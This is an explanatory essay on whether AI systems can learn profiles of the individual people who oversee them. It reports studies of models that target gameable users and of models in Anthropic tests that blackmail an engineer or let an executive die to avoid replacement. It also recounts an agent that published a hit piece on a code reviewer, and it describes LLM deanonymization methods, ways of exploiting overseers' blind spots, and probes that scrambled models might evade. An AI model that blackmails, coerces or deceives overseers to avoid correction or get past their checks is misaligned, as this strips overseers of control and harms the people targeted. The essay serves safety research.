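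In another version, the two groups started out identical, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The developer could have kept this model from finding a cue only by hiding people's replies from it.

Targeting is also hard to catch. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An auditor who read 50 of its conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. If a transit system had learned to mislead only one of 50 officials, the other 49 could truthfully report that it had never misled them.

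Williams and colleagues think that the paid annotators whose ratings train most models are harder to target than users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The model that misled evaluators in Wen's experiment had no such information either. An annotator who rates a conversation they took part in is an exception, because the model can learn something about them from the conversation. A transit official who sends notes to the system and then approves its plans is in much the same position.

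The experiment shows that a simple training method can find people who reward harmful advice, if they exist. It can't show how many real people would do so, because the researchers wrote the gameable users to reward it. The MIST results suggest that more recent models may also respond strongly to a short note about a user, but the models in that benchmark were adopting the user's opinion and had not been trained on that user's ratings.

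### A secret in the emails

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment in which an AI system used a private fact against someone with power over it. Nolan (2025) describes the original version in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the decision was having an affair. The researchers left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and encouraged it to think about long-term consequences. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

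In June 2025, Anthropic reported test results for 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. iAfrica also reports 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9% for OpenAI's o3 in an adjusted version of the test.

These figures are a poor guide to how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. According to Nolan, the researchers said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. But the target was an overseer who could have the system switched off, which makes this experiment more relevant here than experiments with students or survey respondents.

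The models' general knowledge of people supplied most of what the blackmail required. It already included the facts that people hide affairs, fear exposure, and may reverse a decision when frightened. The emails added only that the engineer was making the decision and was having an affair. A model could have used those two facts without being able to predict how the engineer would judge a piece of work.

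This stretches the idea of an overseer model. A system with a good understanding of general psychology can predict how the engineer will react to one particular threat just from knowing that the engineer is having an affair. That single fact is not a profile, and no amount of data about the engineer's past verdicts would have revealed it. To prevent this kind of blackmail, a developer would have to keep the system from learning overseers' secrets as well as their habits, and the simplest way would be not to let it read their email.

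It also shows how an average could mislead. Most people's work emails probably contain nothing a system could use to coerce them. If researchers gave a system the mailboxes of 1,000 overseers and measured how much more often they complied with it, the average increase might be tiny, even if the system could control a few of them completely.

Running the same scenario without the affair would show how much the secret mattered. Some models might give up, while others might find another way to avoid being replaced, perhaps by inventing an accusation. In that case, withholding the secret would have achieved less than it seemed to.

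Anthropic's most extreme scenario required even less knowledge of the person. The models could let a company executive die by canceling an emergency alert, and most were willing to when the executive planned to replace them and had goals that conflicted with theirs. The researchers called this setup "extremely contrived." This requires knowing who is in danger and that people in such danger can die, but not predicting what the executive thinks, so a rule against overseer models wouldn't cover it.

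### Leaving the knowledge and changing the behavior

Anthropic has since greatly reduced blackmail in its own models without making them ignorant of people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behavior mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Faced with a company mailbox and a threat of replacement, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

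The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This lowered the average misconduct rate across three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the best set modeled on the tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

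This training changed what the models did with the information they had. It did not remove the information that people fear exposure, and the affair was still in the emails. This gives some support to Christiano's view that a system that acts against people once it understands them has a deeper fault, since the developer found a cause and could address it.

A low score on a known test is limited evidence that the problem is gone. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations very different from those scenarios. The test is also famous by now. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) saw no blackmail in a small replication with newer models, and they say researchers need harder, less widely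 known scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for other failures in models from six developers and found several. In one group of simulations, models coached people to disclose confidential information. Because the researchers were looking for bad behavior, their results don't show how common it is.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real-world case. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change. Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), says this was routine because the project requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent then published an angry article about Shambaugh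 and, according to Willison (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, posted a link to it in response to the rejection. Lynch and colleagues interpret the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision.

Shambaugh judged the agent's work and so was one of its overseers, though without the power to retrain it or switch it off. The agent apparently had no secret to threaten Shambaugh with, but it had the name of the person who rejected its code, and it could infer from general knowledge of people that a public attack might hurt. Hiding the reviewer's name would have made a personal attack harder, though the agent could still have attacked the project.

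## Whether a system can work out who its overseers are

Hiding an overseer's name or habits doesn't help if the system can work them out. A city could delete every mention of its transport official from a planning system's data, but the notes and verdicts the official sends would still reveal a little about the official's identity and way of judging. If a system can rebuild a model of the overseer from such clues and its general knowledge of people, deleting data won't be enough to enforce the narrower rule.

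A system can usually identify a person by name from their writing only if it has already read other things they wrote, but it can learn the habits of someone whose writing it has never read from their verdicts alone.

### A name from 125 words

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has published a great deal online, keeps private tests for new AI models. In one, Piper gives a model some unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. Models had usually given flattering wrong answers, but SFist (2026) reports that on April 17, 2026, Piper announced that Anthropic's recently released Claude Opus 4.7 had finally passed.

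Piper describes the tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Opus 4.7 named Piper from 125 words of a draft about a foreign political comedy, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory and used incognito mode. To check that the account wasn't revealing the answer, a friend ran the test on another computer and Piper repeated it through the API, the interface that programmers use, both with the same result.

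A political column narrows the range of likely authors, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Opus 4.7 gave the right name for a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Piper acknowledges that the model might have inferred the name from the application essay's subject, competitive debating. Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, ran a similar test. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes McArdle as saying that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her.

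Less prominent writers had mixed results. One blogger, who claimed to be among the most minor internet personalities, found that Opus 4.7 reliably identified them as the author of two new paragraphs about jiu-jitsu, a subject they had hardly mentioned online. Someone else tried eight passages and got four correct answers, but thought the subject matter explained the correct answers better than the style did.

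Opus 4.7 could not identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private Discord channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. Piper thinks that friends pick up each other's writing style. A reader suggested a less impressive explanation: the model had learned from its training data that Piper likes to play this guessing game, so it tried Piper and people like Piper first.

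Another reader kept getting wrong answers, then noticed that most of them were writers listed in the reader's own saved preferences. Once the reader deleted the list, the model named Piper every time. The software around a model may supply clues that the text doesn't, and may even supply the name. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text that the account holder had written. If a transit system's software passes along the official's email address, the system can identify the official without analyzing any prose.

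### Reviewers whose names were never public

Desai and colleagues also ran a much larger test, on people fairly similar to overseers. In 2020, 3,342 researchers wrote 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names became public. One of the study's authors, a former program chair of the conference, still had access to both. He gave each model one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it.

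Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The figure was 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models could not have memorized who wrote these reviews, and it is unlikely that thousands of reviewers were all known for playing guessing games with chatbots.

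These reviewers judged people's work, but their job was much like that of an overseer who reads an AI system's plan and recommends accepting or rejecting it. Some of the people who test advanced AI systems probably also review for such conferences.

Models mostly recognize people whose writing they have already seen. Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it identified 2% of comments by people who had not been active in that forum over the previous year and 69% of comments by people who had posted there more than 500 times.

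A transport official who has never published anything is therefore fairly safe from this kind of recognition, but the people who oversee advanced AI systems may not be. In 2026, an AI safety researcher with little online presence beyond Twitter and one discussion forum asked a new Claude model about their own name, without letting it search the web. The model recognized the name, and several others in the field got the same result with theirs. This doesn't directly show that the model could recognize these people's unsigned writing, but Desai's familiarity ratings suggest that a model that is very familiar with someone's name can often recognize their prose.

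The amount of text also matters. Six reviewers gave Desai and colleagues 398 of their private reviews. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries written for the people making the final decision. Only two of the six wrote meta-reviews, so length may not be the whole explanation. Content can also identify a reviewer. In a separate set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 80% of the time when reviewers cited their own work and 17% of the time when they didn't.

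The note "take another look at the budget" has only six words and no citations, so a model could infer almost nothing about who wrote it if anyone in the world might have. But an AI system at a transit agency may only have to choose among the ten officials in one department. Suppose all ten are equally likely to have written the note before the system considers its wording, and the wording is 20 times as likely to come from one official as from each of the other nine. The system can then be 69% sure that this official wrote it. With a million possible writers, the same clue would make it about 0.002% sure.

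### Matching two anonymous records

A system that can search doesn't need to have seen a person's writing in training. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can match an anonymous record to another record of the same person. Their method has four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and summarizes anything that might help identify them, such as their job, city, interests and opinions.
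2. Search: a program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. Reason: a model compares the most promising candidates and picks the likeliest match.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, so that it can give an answer only when the score is high enough.

They measured success by precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of people it matches correctly. A cautious system can have high precision and low recall because it rarely answers.

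In one test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99% precision, the system found 45% of them. An older method that compares fixed attributes, such as cities and employers, found 0.1%. Having many more candidates gave people only modest protection, as recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with the full 89,000.

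Matching was much harder when the records contained less. In another test, the system saw only people's opinions of films, taken from different Reddit communities. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

Lermen and colleagues also gave AI agents web access and asked them to find the real names behind 338 Hacker News profiles. The agents got 226 right and 25 wrong, for $1 to $4 per profile. These results probably overstate how easy it is to find someone who is trying to hide, because the people in the test had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers chose them so that they could check the answers, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. A smaller test used interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect the privacy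 of the scientists interviewed. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, though they could not be certain.

Another of their tests is more relevant to overseers because it involved no names. The researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and asked the system to match 5,000 earlier parts against 10,000 later ones. It matched about a third of them at 99% precision. A transit system with similar abilities might notice that the reviewer behind a new anonymous account is the person who rejected its tunnels last year, and resume using what it had learned about them. But many of the Reddit histories contained hundreds of comments, far more than an official who writes one-line notes would produce in a year.

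### Refusals and wrong guesses

Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next version, seemed at first to have lost the ability that Piper had found. The blogger with the jiu-jitsu paragraphs tried prompts as close as possible to those that had worked on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 refused much more often and never guessed correctly. It sometimes insisted that it could not do the task and that earlier Claude models could not either.

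Others had different results. One writer got a correct answer from 500 words of an unpublished post. With another text, the same writer had to spend four turns persuading Opus 4.8 to guess, and its first 20 guesses were wrong. Opus 4.7 named the writer from that text without persuasion.

Anthropic might have trained the model not to identify people, trained it not to guess when it is unsure, or changed something else that made it worse at the task. People outside the company couldn't tell which. The difference matters a lot for the narrower rule, because a model that has learned not to say who someone is might still use that information.

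Later results show that a refusal can be weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code and through the API. It gave no answer for 323 of them in Claude Code but for only 14 through the API, so most of the refusals in Claude Code must have been due to the setting rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. When one safety researcher asked a Claude model about the researcher's own name, the model's written reasoning sometimes showed that it recognized the name even though it then refused to answer.

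A wrong guess is also weak evidence that a system can't identify someone, because the result can change from run to run and with the amount of reasoning. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment, it was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%. For the other 12%, it was right in some runs and wrong in others. For a small group of accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

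A system that can't name the right person may still make a useful guess. If it mistakes the official for a close colleague who trained in the same department, it may still be right about which forecasts the official trusts. But it could also be confidently wrong and tailor its plans to someone who won't read them.

A model's explanation of how it recognized someone is weak evidence of how it actually did so. Piper found that models' explanations were often nonsense and suspects that the models made them up afterward. Desai and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check factual claims in four models' explanations of their guesses about ICML reviewers. The system judged 96% of the claims it could assess to be supported, but a claim can be true without being the reason for the guess.

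The successful tests show that Claude can often name the writer when someone asks it to. Piper goes further than this in concluding that Claude knows exactly who it is talking to within a few exchanges. The experiments did not check whether a model that is busy with another task, such as planning bus routes, forms any view about who will read its work. To find that out, a researcher would have to look for differences in the work itself or inside the model.

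### From a name to a profile

An overseer's name helps a system predict their judgments only if the system can link the name to a profile of that person, which it may be able to do if the person has published a lot. For example, ten essays by an AI safety researcher about what counts as good evidence of safety more or less amount to a profile of how that researcher judges such evidence.

Desai and colleagues found some evidence that a model can imitate a person's writing style when given only their name. They gave Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a forum, with no sample comments, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognized from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that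 it neither rated as familiar nor had recognized.

Imitating a person's writing is easier than imitating their judgment, though, and nobody asked human readers whether the written imitations were convincing. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins that had hundreds of a person's survey answers, and the twins still did poorly at predicting how that person differed from others. For most overseers, a record of their verdicts would probably be more useful to a system than their name.

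### A profile from verdicts alone

Suppose the official scores plans anonymously from 1 to 10, and the system tries to predict how this official will score the next plan with a tunnel. The average official gives tunnel plans a 6. Some officials are stricter than others, and *T* is the variance of their personal averages. Each official's scores also vary from plan to plan, for reasons such as mood and details the system can't foresee, and *N* is the variance of that noise.

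The system has two sources of information, the average for all officials and this official's own record. The best way to combine them is to give each a weight in proportion to how reliable it is. After *n* scores, the weight on the official's own record is

*w* = *nT* / (*nT* + *N*),

and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, goes to the average for all officials. Before the first score, *w* is 0, and the system treats the official like any other. As the scores accumulate, *w* approaches 1.

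If *T* is 1 and *N* is 4, the weight on the official's own record is 0.5 after four scores and 0.9 after 36. If the official's first four tunnel scores average 4, the system should expect a long-run average of 5, halfway between 4 and 6. If the average is still 4 after 36 scores, the system should expect 4.2, and by then it has a good estimate of how much this official dislikes tunnels.

A system tends to learn an overseer's profile fastest when overseers differ most, which is also when the profile is most useful. If *T* were 4 instead of 1, the weight would reach 0.8 after four scores. If *T* were 0.1, the weight after four scores would be only 0.09, but a profile would hardly matter because the officials would nearly all judge alike.

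The narrower rule permits general knowledge, such as the average for all officials, but this knowledge gives the system a head start on learning what the rule forbids. In this model, the head start is equivalent to *N*/*T* scores, or four when *T* is 1 and *N* is 4. A system that started with no idea how officials score tunnels would need eight scores to estimate this official's average as accurately as a system with general knowledge could after four. The head start matters much less after 36 scores, which the other system would need 40 to match.

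General knowledge helps more if it includes the ways in which people differ. Suppose an official might care about any of 100 kinds of flaw, but there are only eight types of official, and all officials of the same type react in the same way. If the system knows the types, three well-chosen yes-or-no verdicts can be enough to identify an official's type, since three verdicts have eight possible combinations. The system can then predict the official's reaction to all 100 kinds of flaw. Without knowing the types, it would have to learn the official's reaction to each kind of flaw separately.

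Developers already use a version of this idea to personalize language models, although real people don't fit into eight types. Most reward models pool everyone's judgments, and *PerSPL* (2026) points out that this can hide systematic disagreements between users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a method in which the developer first uses many people's judgments to learn general features that preferences depend on, perhaps brevity or politeness. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and learns only how much weight that person gives to each one, which takes just a few examples.

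Experiments with a similar method suggest that predictions depend mostly on the shared knowledge. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares three ways of predicting which of two responses a new user will prefer. With fewer than ten answers from the user, the method that combined those answers with patterns learned from other people scored 10 to 15% higher than a model of the average user on a standard measure of how well a model tells preferred responses from rejected ones. A model trained only on the new user's answers did poorly.

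*P-GenRM* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose from 60% with one past choice per user to 65% with two and 73% with three, where a coin flip would get 50%. A fourth choice did not improve accuracy. So these profiles need only a few choices to form but stay fairly crude, at least with this method.

These people were mostly users, not overseers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) comes closer, since one of its two datasets contains the choices of people whose task was to compare summaries of Reddit posts, each identified by an ID number. To adapt the model to each person it had not seen before, the researchers set aside 50 of that person's comparisons. The only identifying information the method needs is the ID number, which shows which judgments came from the same person.

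A system can't build a record like this if it can't tell which verdicts belong together, or if nothing it learns carries over from one verdict to the next. The formula also assumes that the official's standards stay the same. If the official stops objecting to tunnels after the city builds a popular one, 36 old scores will mislead the system, which would do better to give more weight to recent scores.

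Learning what an official overlooks takes different evidence from learning what the official likes. If every ridership forecast the system submits is sound, the official will approve them with or without reading them, so the system can't tell which is happening. It can learn that the official skips the forecasts only if some of them contain errors, the official approves them anyway, and the system knows about the errors. A careful system would get this evidence only occasionally, from its own mistakes, but a system willing to submit bad forecasts on purpose could get it at any time.

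## Ways to withhold a model of the overseers, and how to check that it is absent

A system can start building a profile of its overseers from a series of unsigned verdicts, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to control what the system learns in training, what it sees while it works, and what it keeps afterward. Changing the training data mostly hides who the overseers are, but hiding how they judge depends much more on what the system sees and keeps once it is in use.

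### Taking people out of the training data

The most thorough way to keep a language model ignorant of a subject is never to train it on text about that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to matter and go straight into the training data.
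2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts labeled, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to be about the dangerous topics.

For most of the training, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the total. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous topics when they couldn't compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

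A company building a transit planner could put the names of the city's officials on such a blocklist. This would keep the system from learning who they are or building profiles of them from what they had published. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering suits a ban on models of particular overseers much better than it suits a ban on all human models. One official's hatred of tunnels might appear in a dozen documents, but readers' tendency to trust a confident summary appears in advertisements, novels and office emails, and a filter that removed all of those would leave little to train on.

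But the company would have to know before training began who the overseers would be, and the data would still include material about an official hired a year later. Filtering out an overseer's published work can also remove useful training data. To hide how an AI safety researcher judges evidence, a developer might have to remove that researcher's papers on how to test AI systems, along with other people's papers that discuss them.

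The bigger problem is that the system can learn from what it reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the biology they had removed from the training data, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. In the transit example, the official's verdicts on the system's plans reveal the most about the official. The system receives these verdicts while it is working, so it could still learn the official's habits from them even if filtering had removed the official's biography.

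The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. This is less reassuring for a system that keeps training on its overseers' ratings, because there is much less to learn about one person's habits than about biology. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of flaw, a full list of one overseer's blind spots contained about 47 bits of information, which a few hundred approvals and rejections might supply.

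### Making a trained model forget

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to remove something it has already learned. The developer typically prepares one set of texts to forget and another to retain, then adjusts the model until it performs badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. Unlike filtering, this can be done for overseers hired after the model was trained. A city could hire an official in March and have the supplier remove them from the model in April. Like filtering, unlearning removes a name and whatever the model can recall about it.

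The evidence for unlearning is worse. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. The two did about equally well on direct questions. But after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the effect of filtering lasted. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that training of the kind used for circuit breaking usually puts a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability itself intact. A city that relied on unlearning would have to test the system again after every update, even those unrelated to its officials.

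Unlike filtering, circuit breaking impaired the models' use of biology supplied in the prompt. This would be awkward to apply to an overseer, because a planner that becomes incoherent whenever it reads about the official can't follow the official's instructions. None of the methods, alone or combined, withstood further training on the forbidden subject together with a passage in the prompt.

Unlearning could reveal what it is meant to hide. Suppose a model contains a little information about nine of the ten officials in a department and none about the tenth. A capable model that detected the gap might infer that the tenth official oversees it. The supplier could avoid this by removing information about all ten, or by also removing information about a few hundred people who don't oversee anything.

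Planting false information seems no more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on fabricated biology, expecting this to protect them better than filtering alone. It made no clear improvement and often raised the models' scores on the test of real knowledge. The researchers suspect that the fabricated material still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Similarly, false stories about an official who loves tunnels might still teach a system that this official's opinion of tunnels matters.

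### Rewriting the overseer's messages

A city could pass every note from the official through a program that rewrites it in plain, standard wording. The program would only have to remove spelling habits, favorite phrases and other marks of personal style, so unlike the translator that turns vague notes into specific instructions, it would not need a model of the official.

Rewriting mainly protects the writer's identity, and only partly. In France, a working group chaired by Daniel Ludet reviewed the online publication of court rulings. Its *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) warns that freely available software can pick out both writing styles and distinctive sequences of facts, and that either may identify someone whose name the courts have removed. Rewriting changes only the style. The anonymous reviewers Claude recognized most easily were those who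 cited their own work, and a rewritten review would still contain those citations.

Rewriting does almost nothing about the profile. "Please reduce the number of tunnels" reveals the same dislike as the official's original wording, and a rejection is still recognizable however it is phrased. Rewriting can also destroy information that an honest system needs. If the rewriting program turns a polite official's "take another look at the budget" into "reduce the budget," it has resolved an ambiguity, possibly incorrectly.

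A form with boxes to tick would remove more style than any rewriting program and would cost less, but the official could no longer raise an objection that wasn't on the form.

### Starting each session with no memory

The developer can also delete everything a system has learned on the job at the end of each session. This targets the profile, because the system can't accumulate a record of an official's verdicts across sessions. With the earlier figures for how officials' scores vary, a system that sees only four scores per session would give the official's own record at most half the weight in its predictions, however many sessions it had.

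But a system can still learn about an overseer within one long session. The system that submitted forty drafts to an anonymous official could have done so in one afternoon. Information can also remain available after the deletion. The project folder may contain last month's plan with the official's comments in the margins, and if the developer uses old sessions as training data, the system may relearn what was deleted.

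A planner with no memory will propose the tunnel again every Monday, and the official will have to repeat the objection. One compromise is to store decisions about the project but not observations about the person, so that the file contains "no tunnels under the river, because of flooding" and not "the official dislikes tunnels." Somebody would have to enforce this distinction, since a long enough list of one official's decisions also shows how that official decides. The compromise might also reduce flattery, since Bensal and colleagues found that short notes about a user's beliefs made models defer to mistakes far more than the full conversation did.

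### Pooling and rotating overseers

Suppose ten officials each score four of forty plans. If each score comes with the official's name, the system can start a separate profile of each official. If the city pools the scores without names, the system can learn little more than a profile of what the department as a whole tends to approve, which still includes any blind spots the officials share.

The city can go further and pick each plan's reader at random after the system has submitted the plan. This protects the city somewhat even if the system already has a complete profile of every official. In the example with 100 kinds of flaw, where each overseer independently has a 10% chance of missing any given kind, a system that knows who will read its plan can almost always get a flaw through. If it knows only that the reader will be one of ten officials, its best choice is the flaw that the most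 officials miss. On average about four of the ten miss that flaw, so it gets through 39% of the time. With 100 officials to pick from, this falls to about 18%, not far above the 10% that a system with no profiles would achieve.

The lottery makes a profile less useful, whether or not the system has one. It also restores some of the protection that disappeared in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where a model learned to give bad advice only to the few users who rewarded it. A system that can't tell who will read a plan has to write for the average reader. The city must still limit resubmissions.

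French courts illustrate why rotating overseers slows profiling without stopping it. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the country's largest judges' union, complains that anyone can use published rulings to label a presiding judge lenient or severe, although the membership of the panels that decide these cases changes at almost every hearing. A panel's ruling is weak evidence about any one member, but a statistician with enough rulings could profile a judge by comparing the panels that included that judge with those that didn't.

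Rotating the overseers makes their work harder. Their standards differ, so the system may get a note in May that contradicts one from April. An overseer who asks for a change may never see whether the system made it.

### How far hiding facts can go

Christiano's 2021 doubts about hiding information concerned knowledge of humans in general. He described two ways an AI could come to say what a human would say instead of what is true.

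In one case, the AI answers questions by reusing a model of humans that it built for some other purpose. An AI with no information about humans couldn't do this, so hiding that information would prevent it. In practice, Christiano expected some information to leak through the things people make. He added that an AI that imitates human answers can exploit the leaked information, while an honest AI may have no use for it, so training would favor the imitator. He thought moderate leaks might be harmless, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

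An AI can also learn from its training how to translate its own picture of the world into the picture a human would have. Hiding facts from the AI doesn't prevent this, because training on humans' answers already gives it enough information to work out how humans see the world.

These two objections apply differently to a particular overseer. Leaks from human artifacts become much less of a problem, since a system can infer a lot about people from a street map but almost nothing about the official who approves metro plans. Learning from answers becomes more of a problem, because if the system trains on the official's verdicts, the developer can't hide them without giving up the training.

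Christiano distrusted secrecy as a safeguard, so he preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of humans and of its own training. Hiding that information does defeat his specific arguments for why honest answers are hard to obtain, though, and he said he might return to it if other approaches failed.

### Testing for a profile

A city that has used some of these measures can check whether they worked by asking the system to predict the official's verdicts. It would need to compare the system's score with the score expected from a system with no profile of the official. If the official rejects 70% of all plans, a program that always predicts rejection is right 70% of the time.

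O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem with a standard four-option test of dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. Similarly, a city could test a system on an official's past verdicts after dropping those that models with no information about the official predict correctly. General knowledge of people should be little help with the rest, so a good score would suggest that the system being tested has a model of this official.

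A bad score would be much weaker evidence. The system might be unwilling to answer, as some Claude models refused to name writers they could recognize, or it might use its knowledge of the official only when writing a plan.

To get around this, a researcher can examine the system's internal state directly. While a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that encode whatever it is keeping track of. A *probe* is a simple program that tries to read one particular fact from these numbers. To find out whether the planner represents its reader, a researcher could:

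1. record the planner's activations while it writes plans for officials who are known to read the ridership forecast and officials who are known to skip it;
2. train the probe to tell these two cases apart;
3. try the probe on plans written for officials it hasn't encountered.

If the probe succeeds at the last step, the activations contain information about whether the reader checks forecasts, but the planner may not use it. The information might come straight from a note in the prompt that doesn't affect its plan. The researcher can check by training a second probe on the prompt alone, and by altering the activations so that they indicate a careful reader. If altering them makes the planner move its errors out of the forecast, it was using the information.

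Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. Researchers have to know which officials skip the forecast before they can train a probe to detect whether a model represents that fact. The most dangerous blind spots may be ones that nobody has noticed, not even the officials who have them.

### A tester who doesn't know the answer

A comment under Christiano's post describes a way to build such a test into training. While the AI works, a second program, the adversary, examines its internal state and tries to extract the facts the AI shouldn't have. The developer trains the AI until the adversary fails.

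The adversary must not know these facts already, or its success wouldn't show that the AI knows them. This is hard to ensure for facts about humans in general. An adversary that can answer questions about people has already learned about people, and a developer can't rerun history with a different human nature to see whether its answers change. If the developer limits the adversary's time or computing power, the adversary may fail to decipher knowledge that the AI does have.

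The narrower rule is easier to check because overseers can differ from one copy of a system to another, while general human nature is the same for all of them. A developer could take 200 copies of a planner, assign each at random to one of ten officials, let them work for a month, and ask the adversary which official each copy had. Even complete knowledge of all ten officials would not reveal the assignments, so an adversary that found no information in the copies would get about 20 right by guessing. If it got 80 right, the copies' internal states would clearly contain information about their overseers.

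The adversary in this test can be knowledgeable and capable, but the copies must still contain the information in a form it can recognize.

### The scrambled model

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, offered prizes for ways to make an AI report what it knows. In the standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A predictor AI forecasts what the camera will show, and a reporter AI answers questions about what the predictor has worked out. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, an honest reporter will answer that the diamond is gone, but a reporter that simulates a human will answer that it is safe, because a person looking at the screen would believe so.

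The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals. Some entrants suggested rejecting any reporter that would be useful for predicting people. To test for this, a second model might try to predict a person's behavior from the reporter's internal state, for example how unsure the person would be. If it could do so easily, the reporter probably contained a model of a human.

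The center's counterexample is a deliberately scrambled human simulator. It gives the same answers as an ordinary one, but its workings are too tangled for anyone to adapt to any other prediction. Cryptographers consider a very strong form of such scrambling plausible. Unscrambling the simulator could be harder than building a new model of humans from scratch, so access to it wouldn't help the tester. If simulating a human is much easier than reporting the truth, even a scrambled simulation could still be easier, and training might settle on it.

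A transit planner with a scrambled model of the official could put its errors where the official never looks, while every probe for that model found nothing. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is absent, but this example gives no reason to think that ordinary training often produces scrambled models. Scrambled models become more likely if the developer trains the system to pass the test, because training then rewards anything that defeats the probe. A developer who uses the probe only for inspection avoids this pressure.

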